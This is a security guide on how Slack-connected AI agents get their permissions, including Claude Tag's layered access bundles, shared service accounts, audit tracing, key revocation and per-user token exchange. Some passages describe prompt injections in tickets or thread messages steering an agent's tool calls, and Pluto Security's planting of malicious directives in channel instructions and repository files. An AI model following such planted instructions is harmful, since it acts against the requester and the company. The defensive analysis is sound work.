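Soon after the launch, the security company Tenable reported in *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (July 15, 2026) that OAuth connectors other than GitHub's, such as Google Drive's, reuse the credential of the administrator or owner who connected them. If that were true of every setup, Claude Tag would have the same problem as Priya's agent.

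According to Anthropic's documentation from December 2026, a connector that uses Google sign-in can reach whatever the signed-in account can see, so its access depends on which account the administrator chooses. Anthropic tells administrators to use a dedicated Google account instead of their own, because a new account has no access to the company's files until someone shares them. Tenable's description does not apply if administrators follow that instruction, but it is exactly right if they sign in with their own accounts.

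Tenable found that Claude Tag connects to GitHub with an installation token, which belongs to the Claude GitHub App and not to the person who installed it, so the administrator cannot make Priya's mistake with that connection.

Anthropic wrote in June that no personal credentials are used, so a shared channel "can never become a side door" into someone's private documents. For the Google connectors, that is true only if the administrator signed in with the agent's own account rather than a person's. Anyone reviewing an existing installation should check Google's audit log to see which account is used, since a connector labelled as Claude's could be using a person's login.

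### OpenAI's agent-owned connections

OpenAI's workspace agents are shared assistants that people build in ChatGPT and can connect to a Slack channel. For each app the agent uses, the builder chooses between the end user's own account and an "agent-owned account", a connection that everyone using the agent shares. An agent can work in Slack only if all its apps use shared connections, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that this is because Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who invokes the agent.

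The label "agent-owned" describes who may use the connection, and the account behind it can still be a builder's personal account. OpenAI warns that, in that case, other people may access the builder's data or trigger actions through the connection. It recommends using a service account with only the access the agent needs.

Administrators can partly enforce this with permissions. One permission lets members publish agents to the company directory, and a separate one lets them publish agents with agent-owned connections. A company can give the second permission only to a few people who know how to set up service accounts. But that permission covers both personal and shared connections, so it doesn't control which account those people choose.

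By default, an agent asks for approval before it changes anything in an app. Builders can also add constraints, such as allowing email only to the company's own domain. Like Claude Tag's path limits, these constraints restrict the request but do not filter the data the app returns.

An agent with a dedicated account still partly depends on its builder. While the agent is active in Slack, only its owner can add or update its apps, and editors cannot transfer ownership. The company should arrange a transfer before the owner leaves, even if every connection uses a service account.

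### Gumloop's organization service account

Gumloop, another agent platform, normally runs a Slack request with the requester's own Gumloop account. For requesters without one, an organization can create a service account that nobody can log in to. Gumloop uses it only if an administrator has registered the Slack workspace and someone has opted the agent in.

The service account starts with no connected apps, so the builder has to attach an agent-owned credential for each app the agent needs, such as GitHub or Google Drive. The service account determines which tools and models a Gumloop request may use, and the account behind the attached credential determines what the request can reach in the connected system, so both accounts need tight limits.

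Each organization can have only one active service account, which all its opted-in agents share. If an HR agent and an engineering agent both use it, its role has to allow the tools that either one needs. The organization can still separate their data by attaching a different credential to each agent. If someone copies an agent or moves it to another team, Gumloop drops the attached credentials, so the copied or moved agent needs checking before people rely on it.

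Gumloop keeps better records of who made each request than a service account alone would provide. It stores the requester's Slack workspace ID, user ID and display name with each conversation. It also prevents guests and people from other companies in shared channels from using the service account.

Old defaults can undermine this setup. Kadoa, a data-extraction service, also lets agents connect through service accounts. It assigns connectors made before those accounts had names to a default account with the Admin role. An inventory of service accounts should include each account's role.

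### Finding out who asked

When the agent has a dedicated account, the connected system correctly records that the agent acted, but not who sent the Slack message that prompted the action. To identify that person, an investigator has to match the system's record with a record of the message. This is simple for code changes in Claude Tag, because each pull request links back to the Slack thread it came from, but it takes more work elsewhere.

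Suppose a data warehouse's log shows that Claude's service account read a customer table at 14:07 on Thursday. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the investigator can use the Compliance API, an interface for retrieving company records. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* documents the fields, which allow a search like this:

1. Copy the time, the account name and the text of the query from the warehouse's log.
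2. List Claude Tag sessions that began before 14:07. The list has no filter for recent activity, so the search may have to go back several days to find a thread that began on Monday. A filter by user would hide the relevant sessions, because they belong to the agent.
3. Read the transcripts and find the tool call that contains the query. The API cuts off long tool inputs at 10,000 bytes unless the investigator asks for more.
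4. Go back to the message that led to the call. Its "sent_by_user_id" field identifies the sender if Anthropic could attribute the message, and is empty otherwise.
5. Find the same message in Slack by its text and time. The session fields do not include the address of the Slack thread.

The list also has a "started_by_user" field, which can be empty too. In a thread with several people, someone other than the person who started the session may have asked for the query, so the investigator should not stop at that name.

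When two people ask the agent for something in the same minute, time alone is weak evidence of which request produced a log entry. The query text is usually enough to tell. Teams without the Compliance API have to search Slack around the time of the log entry and compare the agent's answers with the data it read.

The connected system's log is a better starting point than Anthropic's records for checking what Claude Tag did. Anthropic now states that there is no per-action log of who asked, and that its export of network events can miss requests, so a missing entry doesn't show that no request was made. Some descriptions overstate these records. The Cloud Security Alliance states that Anthropic's own log ties each task to a requester, and Anthropic wrote in June that it records every network call made with the agent's credentials.

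A team that builds its own agent can make it much easier to match Slack requests to the connected system's records. For each tool call, the program can save the requester's Slack ID, the channel, the thread's timestamp, the tool, its arguments and the time. It should also save any request number the connected system returns. The change is small because the tutorial's program already receives the sender's ID in Slack's signed event, though it ignores it. The ID must come from that event and not from the transcript, which a participant can fake.

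Even a complete record identifies only the person whose message came before the call. If a prompt injection in a ticket triggered the call, that person may have asked for something harmless. Scheduled work may have no such message, so the investigator needs the name of whoever created the schedule, which Claude Tag shows on its Activity page.

### Revoking access and changing keys

A dedicated account lets the company cut off the agent without locking out an employee. How much stops depends on what the administrator removes:

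| Action | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a credential from Claude Tag | Claude's use of that credential | Use of the key by anyone who has a copy |
| Revoke the key in the connected system | Every use of that key | The agent's work in other systems |
| Remove a federated AWS role from Claude Tag | New requests, within about a minute | Credentials already issued, for up to an hour |
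| Remove Gumloop's service account | All agent access for people without Gumloop accounts | Requests from people with their own accounts |

If a key may have leaked, the administrator has to revoke it in the connected system, because only that system can block a copied key. Deleting the key from the agent's settings leaves any copies working.

Anthropic says an advantage of agent identity is central revocation, because revoking one identity ends Claude's access everywhere that identity was used. This is much quicker than searching dozens of employees' accounts for the agent's connections. In Okta's survey of security executives, only 26% of organizations could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes.

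Revoking the agent's account stops every job that depends on it. If one account serves the incident channel, the weekly sales report and a nightly check for failed payments, revoking it because of a problem in the sales report also stops the payment check. Nobody may notice until a failed payment goes unreported. Giving each job its own account limits the interruption but adds more credentials to manage.

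The inventory should therefore list the scheduled jobs that use each account and the person responsible for each job. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel can ask for a list of that channel's scheduled work. The administrator can then warn the people responsible before a planned shutdown, or check what has stopped after an emergency one.

Regularly replacing a key, called rotation, need not interrupt the agent's work. If the service allows two keys at once, the administrator creates a second one for the same account, puts it in the agent's settings and runs a test request. Once the new key appears in the service's log, the administrator revokes the old one. The account's name and permissions stay the same, so the audit trail continues. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 33% of organizations did not know how often they rotate their agents' credentials.

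In an emergency, revoking the keys in the connected systems stops the agent's access just as well as disconnecting the whole Slack workspace, and it preserves the transcripts for the investigation. Disconnecting the workspace deletes its Claude Tag transcripts, and nobody can recover them through the Compliance API.

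## Limiting access by channel and by who may ask

If engineers use the agent to look at code and salespeople use it to look up customers, one dedicated account for both lets each group ask about the other's data. A company can avoid this by giving the agent a different identity in each channel. The agent's access then depends on the channel, not on who asks, so adding a colleague to a channel also gives them that channel's access through the agent.

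### From a list of channels to a map

The allowlist in Arcade's tutorial controls where the agent answers but not what it can reach, because every approved channel uses the same identity. Suppose Priya's company approves the incident channel first and adds the support channel's ID to the allowlist a month later. That change alone lets support staff ask the agent about the engineers' repositories.

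Arcade notes that channels with different permissions need either separate deployments or a map from channel IDs to identities. A small map could look like this:

| Channel | Identity | Accounts behind it | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | agent-incidents | A GitHub user that can read six repositories, and a PagerDuty user | The GitHub and PagerDuty read tools |
| Support | agent-support | A service account in the ticket system | Ticket search |
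| Any other | None | None | None |

For each mention, the program reads the channel ID from Slack's event, looks up that channel's identity in the map, and sends it to Arcade in place of the fixed ARCADE_USER_ID. Slack signs the event, so nobody can use another channel's identity by naming that channel in a message. The tool list must also come from the map, or the model will have the GitHub tools in the support channel.

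The map helps only if the identities use different accounts. If Priya authorizes two identities while signed in to GitHub as herself, both get her GitHub permissions. Datadog access is harder to divide because the tutorial stores the keys as secrets in Arcade's dashboard, not under a user ID, so every identity would probably use the same keys. To keep support staff out of the logs, the company has to leave the Datadog tools off support's tool list. If support staff need some of the logs, the company has to run a separate deployment with its own keys.

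A channel that is missing from the map should get no access, but not every product works that way. Agent Mesh, a platform from the software company Solace, runs requests from shared Slack channels as a "system user", and an administrator can choose one with narrow permissions for each Slack connection. Solace's *Slack Entrypoints* explains that if the administrator leaves this setting empty, requests still run as a built-in default user. That user can start any agent or workflow that does not require specific permissions, so an empty setting gives a channel more access than a narrowly permissioned system user would.

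### How Claude Tag combines grants

Claude Tag has a map of this kind built in. Administrators attach access bundles at three levels, which Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* calls scopes. The widest, named Slack, covers every channel in every connected workspace. The next covers one workspace, and the narrowest covers one channel. A channel receives the bundles from all three, so a bundle attached to the channel adds to those from the wider scopes and never replaces them.

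Claude Tag is still in beta, and its rules have changed since the launch. As of December 2026, the result of an overlap depends on the kind of grant:

- If two bundles have a credential for the same host, Claude uses the one from the narrowest scope. If the service rejects that credential, Claude does not try the other.
- Repositories and plugins add up. The channel gets every one that any of its bundles contains.
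- Claude reads the written instructions from all three scopes, in order from widest to narrowest.

Suppose a company has 120 repositories, and an Owner (the highest administrator role) granted all of them at the Slack level so that people could search the code from anywhere. Later, an administrator sets up a private channel for payment incidents. Its 40 members are the same as in the earlier example, with 25 engineers who can read 30 repositories and 15 people who can read none. The administrator attaches a bundle with the six repositories the job needs and a read-only key for the data warehouse.

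| Grant | At the Slack level | On the channel | What the channel gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All 120 | 6 | All 120 |
| Warehouse key | Read and write | Read-only | Read-only |
| Datadog key | Read logs | None | Read logs |

The administrator meant to limit the channel's access in every row but succeeded only with the warehouse. Excess access, the count of repositories that members gain through the agent, should have been 90 but is 4,050, as high as with the builder's personal account. The bundle's page lists only six repositories, so a reviewer who checks bundles one at a time would miss the problem. Pluto Security, which sells security for AI tools, gave the same warning after testing Claude Tag in July 2026 and advises reviewing the combined set on each channel.

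To limit access to the repositories, the Owner has to remove the broad grant from the Slack level and attach it only where people need it. The company can also limit access in GitHub itself by installing the Claude GitHub App on selected repositories instead of the whole organization. Then no bundle can grant access to private repositories outside that selection.

If the read-only warehouse key expires, Claude's queries fail, which is inconvenient but safe. But if someone then removes the expired key from the channel, the channel inherits the read-and-write key from the Slack level. To prevent this, the administrator should add the replacement before removing the expired key, or remove the read-and-write key from the Slack level.

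Two credentials for the same host at the same level are also a problem, because administrators cannot choose which one Claude uses. Anthropic points out that if administrators can't predict which credential will be used, security reviewers can't either.

Administrators can easily grant wider access than they intend. When Pluto Security tested the setup in July, the dialog offered "Whole workspace (Recommended)" by default, and the single-channel option was less obvious. Access changes take full effect only in new threads. A running thread keeps the plugins and instructions it started with, so testing a change there may give a misleading result.

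### How much a channel can safely hold

Nearly every full member of a workspace can use the bundles a company attaches at the Slack or workspace level. They do not have to join a particular channel, because they can create one and invite Claude, or use a group direct message. Anthropic gives group direct messages the workspace and Slack bundles, and administrators cannot attach a different bundle to one of them.

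For individual channels, Anthropic suggests matching the access to the least-privileged member. This works when permissions are nested, so that each person can open everything that the person below them can. Often they aren't. A finance analyst may have the billing tables but no code, while an engineer has the code but no billing tables. Neither is the least privileged. In the notation used earlier, where A is the set of resources the agent can reach and U(p) is what person p can reach without it, excess access is zero only if

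A ⊆ U(p) for every person p who may ask

The agent may then hold only what all of them already have in common. For the analyst and the engineer, that could be nothing.

The payments channel has the same problem. Its 15 non-engineers can't read any repositories, so under this rule the agent shouldn't read any either, and it couldn't do its job. The company can move the engineers to their own channel or decide that the non-engineers may learn what is in the six repositories.

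### How access widens without a new grant

**Public channels** let people give themselves access. Anthropic warns that a bundle on a public channel serves anyone who joins, so the join policy "becomes the effective access control". Suppose the payments channel were public in a workspace with 300 full members, and only the 25 engineers could read the six repositories. Even without the wide grant, excess access would be 275 × 6 = 1,650 instead of 90, because any full member could join and ask. Anthropic advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels, where the people who can add members control who gets access.

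An Owner can also grant access by channel name, using a rule that attaches a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern. With the pattern inc-*, for example, each new incident channel gets the incident tools automatically. The rule also makes Claude join matching public channels when someone creates or renames them. Only an Owner can write the rule, but anyone who can rename a channel can bring it under the rule. If a member renames a public channel from "payments-chat" to "inc-payments", Claude joins, and everyone there can use the incident credentials in a new thread.

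Creating a channel has the same effect. The rule also covers private channels that Claude has joined by invitation, so a member could create a private channel with a matching name, invite Claude, and use the incident credentials where no colleague would see the requests.

The asterisk in the pattern matches any run of characters, so inc* without the hyphen would also cover channels named "income-tax" and "incentives". An administrator can add a blocked pattern, which overrides the rule, for names that should never carry access. Anthropic notes exceptions in some Enterprise Grid setups, where a large company links several Slack workspaces. A self-built agent's map can avoid relying on names by using channel IDs, which stay the same when a channel is renamed.

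Guests and people from other companies come under one setting with three values:

| Value | Channel with a guest | Channel shared with another company |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict (default) | Claude does not answer | Claude does not answer |
| Channel only | Claude answers, guests included, with what administrators attached to the channel itself | The same |
| Full access | Claude answers with inherited grants as well | The same as "Channel only" |

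The setting covers both cases, so an administrator who changes it for a whole workspace to let contractors use Claude also turns Claude on in the channels it shares with other companies. Administrators can avoid this by changing the setting for a single channel instead.

"Channel only" removes everything inherited but keeps the grants attached directly to the channel. A company that follows the usual advice attaches its most powerful credentials directly to a few private channels, so those credentials remain available. If such a channel allows "Channel only" and someone later shares it with a supplier, the supplier's staff can ask Claude to use the credentials, even though the administrator attached them before the sharing. Bundles from channel rules do not carry over to channels shared with another company.

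In July 2026, Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* described Claude as always off in channels shared with other companies, with no setting to change that. An older review may be wrong on this point.

If a channel is shared between workspaces inside one company, and all of them belong to the same Claude organization, Claude answers there with only the grants from the Slack level. In the payments example, Claude would then have the read-and-write warehouse key in that channel instead of the read-only one.

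### Limits on who may ask

By default, people can use Claude Tag without a Claude account. On the Team plan, an Owner can restrict it to people with an account in the company's Claude organization. On the Enterprise plan, the restriction works by role, but turning it on may change very little because every built-in role, including User, grants the use of Claude Tag. To exclude Tom, the contractor, an administrator has to give him a custom role without that capability. Tom still keeps access if he belongs to another group whose role has it.

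A restriction on who may use Claude Tag applies in every channel. Anthropic says Claude Tag has no per-channel list of permitted people. For example, if a payments channel has 40 members and 25 are engineers, the company cannot keep everyone in the channel and let only the engineers use Claude Tag there. It has to give the engineers a separate private channel or take Claude Tag away from the other 15 people in every channel.

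A team that builds its own agent can more easily limit who may use it in each channel. Before calling the model, the program can check the sender's Slack ID against that channel's list of permitted people.

If a restricted member mentions Claude, it refuses, and only that member sees the refusal. Claude also ignores restricted members' messages when it decides whether to reply unprompted. In July, when a restricted member replied in a colleague's thread, Anthropic withheld the text, so Claude could see only that a message had arrived. By December, Claude received the text with a label marking the sender as someone who may not use it. Anthropic states that Claude can read these replies as context but does not act on them.

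The newer arrangement probably gives better answers, because a restricted colleague may have posted the error message everyone is discussing. It is also a weaker barrier than withholding the text entirely, because labeled text can still mislead a model that disregards the label.

OpenClaw, an assistant agent that people run on their own machines and can connect to Slack, has one setting for who may start work and another for whose messages the model receives as background. By default the model receives everyone's messages, but the operator can limit these to messages from permitted senders.

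Role restriction does not cover posts from automated workflows, so a restricted member who can build a workflow may be able to use it to mention Claude. An administrator who relies on the restriction in a channel should find out who can create workflows there.

### Why written instructions do not limit access

An administrator can write instructions for a scope, such as "do not discuss salary data in this channel". Claude reads them before the conversation and usually follows them, but Anthropic calls them "guidance, not an enforced guardrail". Like any prompt, they don't change the account's permissions.

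By default, anyone in the channel who belongs to the company's Claude organization can edit the channel's instructions, which come after the company-wide instructions. A member could write that everyone in the channel has clearance to see salaries. Setting "Channel member edits" to "Block" prevents this, although a channel manager, appointed by an administrator to run the channel's setup, can still make changes. Anthropic says members can also add plugins from the channel's configuration page unless an administrator has restricted editing. They cannot change the channel's credentials or repositories there.

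Instructions are still useful for telling Claude how to do its work. Claude refused all the malicious directives that Pluto Security planted in channel instructions, Slack messages, GitHub issues and repository files, but Pluto warns that a different wording could succeed. The dependable way to keep salaries out of the channel is to give the agent an account that cannot open the salary table.

### Whether an invitation grants access

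Eight days after Claude Tag's launch, Marta Dern of Oasis Security, which sells software for managing non-human accounts, published a hypothetical example of channel-based access in *Claude Tag* (Dern, 2026). A company has a private channel for the launch of a billing feature. The channel's bundle includes the analytics warehouse and two repositories, one of which contains the code for the checkout service. Someone adds a marketer to the channel who has never had access to any of them. She asks Claude how many enterprise accounts signed up last week and gets the number from the warehouse. She could also ask for the checkout code and any API keys that developers had left in it. Dern concludes that inviting someone to a Slack channel now amounts to granting them access.

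Tenable had raised the access model with Anthropic a day earlier, on June 30, through HackerOne, a service for reporting security problems. Anthropic explained the design a little over two hours later. Tenable then sent comments on the setup process, and on July 2 Anthropic confirmed that its product team had them. Tenable's published timeline includes no change to the access model. Anthropic had already described the behaviour openly on June 24, writing that a member without access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow. It called this "unusual" but necessary for agents that work with whole teams.

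Tenable's article, which followed this exchange, says that administrators decide what the agent can reach and that an invitation gives the person invited no new permissions. This is correct as a description of accounts. The marketer still has no login for the warehouse, and she still couldn't open the repository on GitHub herself. She cannot add anything to the bundle. If someone removes her from the channel, she keeps only what she has already read. The model also limits people with wide permissions of their own, because they cannot use those permissions through the channel's shared credentials.

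Pluto Security tried to make Claude reveal messages from a private Slack channel to someone who was not in it, and failed even though Claude was a member. The risk Pluto found comes from the connected systems.

Dern is right about the effect. The marketer could get the signup figure only after the invitation, although nobody had changed the warehouse or the bundle. Under the test that Siu and colleagues propose, the agent is a confused deputy here unless the company has decided that everyone in the channel may see that data. Anthropic concedes much the same point for public channels in its warning about join policies.

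An administrator approved the warehouse for this channel, so her account of a request without any approval goes a little too far. The company could also have required a login and a suitable role before anyone used Claude. Leaving keys in a repository is a mistake with or without the agent, though the agent lets more people find them.

Administrators and the people who invite channel members both decide who gets access, but at different times. An administrator who attaches a bundle to a channel with ten members has those ten in mind. If the channel grows to 40, whoever sent the invitations has given the other 30 access, probably without thinking about what the agent can reach. Tenable recommends that companies require approval for invitations to sensitive channels, let only a short list of people add members, and review that list as often as they review permissions in their other systems.

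Dern adds that the bundle and the members usually stay in place after the project ends. In July, Pluto Security reported that a scheduled task also keeps running after its creator leaves the company, until someone removes that person from the channel. Anthropic has also announced an optional check of the requester's own permissions, which would stop the marketer's request.

### One agent for one trust boundary

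OpenClaw's security guidance states that if several people can message an agent that has tools, each of them can steer its use of the same permissions. Keeping their conversations separate helps with privacy but does not give each person separate permissions. A prompt injection from one person can also affect files or results that the others rely on.

A shared agent therefore suits people inside one trust boundary, a group in which the company would trust each person with everything the agent can do. OpenClaw considers a company agent acceptable if its users form such a group and it does only business work. The agent should run on its own machine with its own accounts, and nobody should sign it in to a personal Google or Apple account. For groups that do not trust one another that much, OpenClaw recommends separate installations with separate credentials.

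The boundary depends on what data the agent can reach as well as who can ask for it. The payments engineers may form one group for reading code, since they can all read it already, but not for reading one another's performance reviews. A company should therefore reconsider the boundary whenever it gives the channel access to a new kind of data.

A list of permitted senders also works only if the software applies it to every kind of input. According to GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026), earlier versions of OpenClaw could accept some Slack button clicks and form submissions before fully checking the sender, so an unauthorized workspace member could add text to an active session. Version 2026.2.25 fixed the flaw.

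### Review checklist

The reviewer should start from the channel, since a bundle's page shows only part of what a channel receives. Claude Tag may list a channel by its raw ID, so a list matching IDs to names helps. For a self-built agent, the same checks apply to its channel map and the accounts in that map.

| Subject | What to check | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | The "Claude's access" table on each channel's page, including the column that shows where each item comes from | Inherited items the channel does not need, above all a grant of every repository |
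| Grants | Services with more than one credential | Two credentials at the same level, or a powerful one that would take over if someone removed the channel's own |
| Members | The member list beside the list of grants | Anyone the company would not trust with all of those grants, and anyone who has left the company or the project |
| Members | Who can join the channel or add others | Powerful credentials in a public channel, or invitations that nobody approves |
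| Members | Roles and groups, if the company restricts Claude Tag by role | People who still have a built-in role or get access through a second group |
| Guests | The guest setting for Slack, the workspace and the channel | Any value other than "Restrict" that covers more channels than the administrator intended |
| Guests | Bundles attached directly to channels that include guests or another company | Credentials that the company would not let those people use |
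| Name patterns | The matching channels on each rule's page | Channels that match by accident, and patterns broad enough to catch more |
| Name patterns | Who can create and rename channels | Powerful bundles on patterns that any member can match |
| Name patterns | Rows marked "Not auto-joined" | Old patterns that still attach bundles in channels Claude has already joined |

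## Running each call with the requester's own permissions

With per-user delegation, the agent runs each tool call with the permissions the requester already has in the connected system. If the data warehouse would refuse a marketer's own query, it also refuses the agent when she asks it to run that query. When access depends on the channel instead, a marketer who joins gets whatever the agent can reach there. Delegation takes much more work than giving the agent one account, because the software has to show each connected system who is asking, and Slack supplies no credential that those systems accept.

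Keycard has published a reference agent that runs each call with the requester's own permissions, and Girouard explains its design. Its identity code is about 1,700 lines long. The design is built around a service that Keycard sells, but the main step follows a public standard. *Slack → RAG MCP Auth Flow*, from the open-source project CNOE, documents a similar flow that uses the free identity server Keycloak.

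### From a mention to a token for one person

Suppose Lena, an engineer in the incident channel, asks the agent to list last night's failed deployments. The company records these in an internal deployment service, where each employee has their own permissions.

The program first has to work out which company account belongs to Lena's Slack ID. With Keycard's agent, Lena connects her Keycard account once, and the app links it to her Slack ID. CNOE's bot searches Keycloak for a user record that contains the ID. If it finds none, it blocks the request and, at most once an hour, sends Lena a sign-in link that only she can see. Girouard treats this mapping as a security boundary because it determines whose permissions a Slack ID gets. If the mapping wrongly pointed to Lena's manager, every later check would let Lena's requests through with the manager's access.

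Lena also has to consent to the agent using the deployment service for her. A consent request in the channel would show everyone there which systems she has not connected, and it would expose a link meant only for her. Keycard's agent therefore sends the request by direct message by default. The model can still post it in the channel, so Girouard tells developers to remove that option.

Next, the program asks a token service for a credential. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines this request. The program sends a subject token, which represents Lena, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. It can also name the target system and the scope it wants. The token service validates the request, applies the company's policy, and returns a new token or an error. In the standard's main example, the new token lasts one minute.

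The program should also have to prove its own identity to the token service. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone holding a stolen token could trade it for others.

Keycard's agent makes this exchange for every configured system before the model starts work and builds the tool list from the results. If the exchange succeeds, the model gets the tool. If Lena has not consented yet, the agent hides the tool and offers her the link. If the exchange is refused or fails for any other reason, the agent leaves the tool out. Two people in one channel can therefore have different tools without any channel settings. Tom, the contractor with no GitHub account, would normally get no GitHub tool, so the model could not look up the payments repository for him.

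The model then chooses a call, and the program sends it with Lena's token. The deployment service must still check whether she may read those particular records, because the tool list only shows that she may use the service. The token doesn't need to be in the model's context. In freeCodeCamp's tutorial on per-user access, the agent holds only an identifier, and the token is used when the program calls the provider.

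### What the token contains

The token for Lena's request could contain these fields. The values are invented, but the field names are standard:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | company-token-service | The service that issued the token |
| sub | lena | The person whose permissions apply |
| act, containing its own sub | incident-agent | The software acting for that person |
| aud | deployment-service | The system that should accept the token |
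| scope | deployments:read | The kind of access the token allows |
| nbf | 14:07:00 | The time from which the token is valid |
| exp | 14:08:00 | The time at which it expires |

The "act" field distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the program sends Lena's token without an actor token, the standard treats the exchange as impersonation, and the deployment service cannot tell the agent from Lena. With the field, the service's log can record that the agent read the deployments on Lena's behalf, so an investigator can see that she did not open the records herself. The permissions may be the same in both cases.

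Not every system accepts such a token. GitHub issues its own, so a service like Keycard has to supply a GitHub credential based on the person's earlier consent. Formats also vary among systems that do accept exchanged tokens. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a common format because existing standards do not define a consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone across token types. A reviewer should therefore look for both the person's and the agent's names in the connected system's log and, if either is missing, in the token service's log.

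The "aud" field limits where a token works. CNOE forwards one token unchanged from the Slack bot through three more components. This is simple to run, but each component then handles a token that the later ones accept. A component can instead use the standard to exchange the token it received for a narrower one before calling the next.

CNOE's bot gets the token by proving its own identity and naming the user it is acting for. Someone who stole the bot's credential could probably request tokens for any linked employee, so that credential needs at least as much protection as a shared account's key. The standard offers a partial safeguard, a "may_act" field in the user's token that identifies who may act for them, but it helps only if the token service requires the user's token in the exchange.

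CNOE's design also has a fallback for when the token is missing. The component that runs the agent can read the user's identity from a line of text at the start of the message. That text is unsigned, so a reviewer should check that it never determines what the agent may reach.

### Lessons from two early errors

Girouard describes two errors in early versions of Keycard's agent. The developers meant to restrict where the agent could send messages, but they let the model waive the channel check and choose who received a direct message. A misled model could therefore have sent data to the wrong place. The current version uses the channel and requester recorded with the original request. Any check around an agent is ineffective if the model supplies the value that decides the outcome.

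The more serious error was that the account-linking request contained an unsigned Slack user ID, so a forged request could attach one employee's access to another person's Slack account. The audit log would then have recorded the wrong employee. Keycard now signs the whole request, including its expiry time, and CNOE signs its linking request too.

A signature shows that nobody has altered the request, but the wrong person could still have opened it. The sign-in page should also display the Slack account it is about to connect and ask the person to confirm it.

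### Approval must use the clicker's permissions

Many agents ask for approval before they delete or change something. In a channel, the person who approves the action may not be the person who requested it.

At a Keycard staff meeting, a colleague of Girouard's clicked to approve deleting an issue in Linear, an issue tracker. The app requested a token for the colleague, but Keycard found that he was not allowed to delete the issue, so it was not deleted. The log recorded the refusal under his name. Without Keycard's check, eve, the underlying framework, would have let any member of the channel authorize the deletion once the approval request appeared there.

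Mattermost, which makes a workplace chat platform similar to Slack, has a stricter rule. Its *Multiplayer Tool Calling* requires the same person to be the initiator, who asks for the action, the approver, who clicks to accept it, and the executor, whose identity the tool uses. If Maya asks for a Jira ticket, the tool runs with Maya's Jira token, and only Maya can accept the call. Her colleague Raj can see the request, but neither he nor an administrator can approve it. The server compares the ID of whoever clicks with the ID it recorded for the conversation, so the rule does not depend on hiding the button from other users.

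Mattermost rejects approval by other channel members because Maya's credentials would then run at someone else's request, which would make the agent a confused deputy. Keycard avoids the same problem by checking the permissions of whoever clicks. Its design suits a company where a junior engineer requests a deletion and a manager with the right to delete approves it. Mattermost's design makes the log easier to interpret, but if Maya goes home without clicking, the call waits indefinitely and nobody else can take it over.

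### Where products still use a shared account

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and owns Slack, offers two kinds of agent. A Service Agent always runs as its own dedicated user, while an Employee Agent follows the Salesforce permissions of the person who invoked it. Only Employee Agents work in Slack, so a company that has already built a Service Agent has to build an Employee Agent to do the same job there. Administrators choose how to match Slack users to Salesforce users, for example by email address. Employees cannot see the agent in Slack unless they have been assigned it in Salesforce.

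OpenAI made the opposite choice for its workspace agents, which generally use shared connections in Slack. Salesforce probably had the easier task, since its agents mainly use data in a system where it already controls accounts and permissions.

Alation sells a catalog that helps employees find and query company data. According to Alation's *Security and permissions*, each person connects their own Alation account to the Slack assistant, and their requests run under their own token. For a warehouse query, Alation uses the person's own database credentials if they have set them up. Otherwise, it can use a shared service account if an administrator has enabled one for that set of data.

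Alation says the assistant has no shared bot account, which is true for catalog access. But when a query falls back to the service account, the warehouse cannot apply the person's own table permissions, so Alation's access rules have to keep out anyone who should not see the data. A reviewer should run the same query as someone with database credentials and as someone without them, then check which account appears in the warehouse's log.

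Mattermost has a similar exception for tool servers where an administrator has set up one shared API key. Only the initiator can approve a call to these servers, but the key determines what the call can reach.

The account type shown on a settings page can also mislead, because an account that looks like a person's may be shared by everyone who uses the bot. Buitenhek (2026), in *Rovo Slack App*, reported that Atlassian's app for searching Confluence from Slack rejected a service account and required a normal user account. Another forum member suggested creating a separate, licensed user for the bot.

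### Claude Tag's direct messages and personal connectors

In a one-to-one direct message, Claude Tag uses the person's own claude.ai account and personal connectors, the tools they have added to that account. Anthropic says pull requests from a direct message still appear under the Claude GitHub App's name, although Claude can use only the repositories connected to the person's account.

Anthropic extended personal connectors to channels on September 24, 2026, according to Sébastien Dubois's notes on Claude Tag. Suppose an employee asks Claude in a channel to find a free half hour in her calendar. Claude shows her a prompt that only she can see, where she can allow the work, allow it but review every result before it appears in the channel, or refuse. If she agrees, Claude reads the calendar with her permissions, and the work is recorded under her name. If a colleague makes the same request,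 Claude can offer to use the colleague's calendar connector but never hers.

The employee can save her choice for future requests in every channel, and Claude then stops showing the prompt. Saving it is convenient but gives her less chance to notice an unexpected use of her account. She can change the choice later in the Claude app in Slack, and she can stop a task that is already using her connectors with a button only she can see.

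Anthropic has turned the feature on for every organization on its Team plan. Administrators cannot turn it off entirely, and can keep a service out of channels only by restricting its connector. A security review from before late September therefore probably misses this access. It may also include Anthropic's June statement that no personal credentials are used in channels, which is no longer correct.

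Personal connectors add to the channel's access and do not replace it. If the channel's Google Drive connector can open a document that the employee cannot, Claude can still read it for her.

### Several people in one thread

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that having an agent act as the user stops working when several people work with the same agent. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no single person's permissions will always be right.

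Girouard proposes choosing the identity for each request. The agent uses Lena's permissions when she asks for the failed deployments, and the product manager's when the manager then asks which customers complained. Slack identifies the sender of each message, so a program can choose whose permissions to use each time instead of picking one person for the whole thread.

Using each requester's own permissions is harder when the requests depend on each other. Suppose Lena asks the agent to fix a bug, the product manager changes the requirements halfway through, and another engineer tells it to include the tests. The resulting pull request belongs to all three. One account for the group makes more sense in this case, because an agent that changed identity with every message might lose access to a repository before finishing.

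Someone else's text can also influence a request that runs under the right person's permissions. Keycard's agent gives the model up to 200 earlier messages from the thread. If one of them contains a hidden instruction to retrieve and delete everything, a later requester could unknowingly trigger it, and the agent would act with that person's permissions. Per-user delegation limits the damage to what the requester can reach, so it protects less when the requester is a senior administrator than when they are a new employee. Girouard recommends limiting how much of the thread the model receives.

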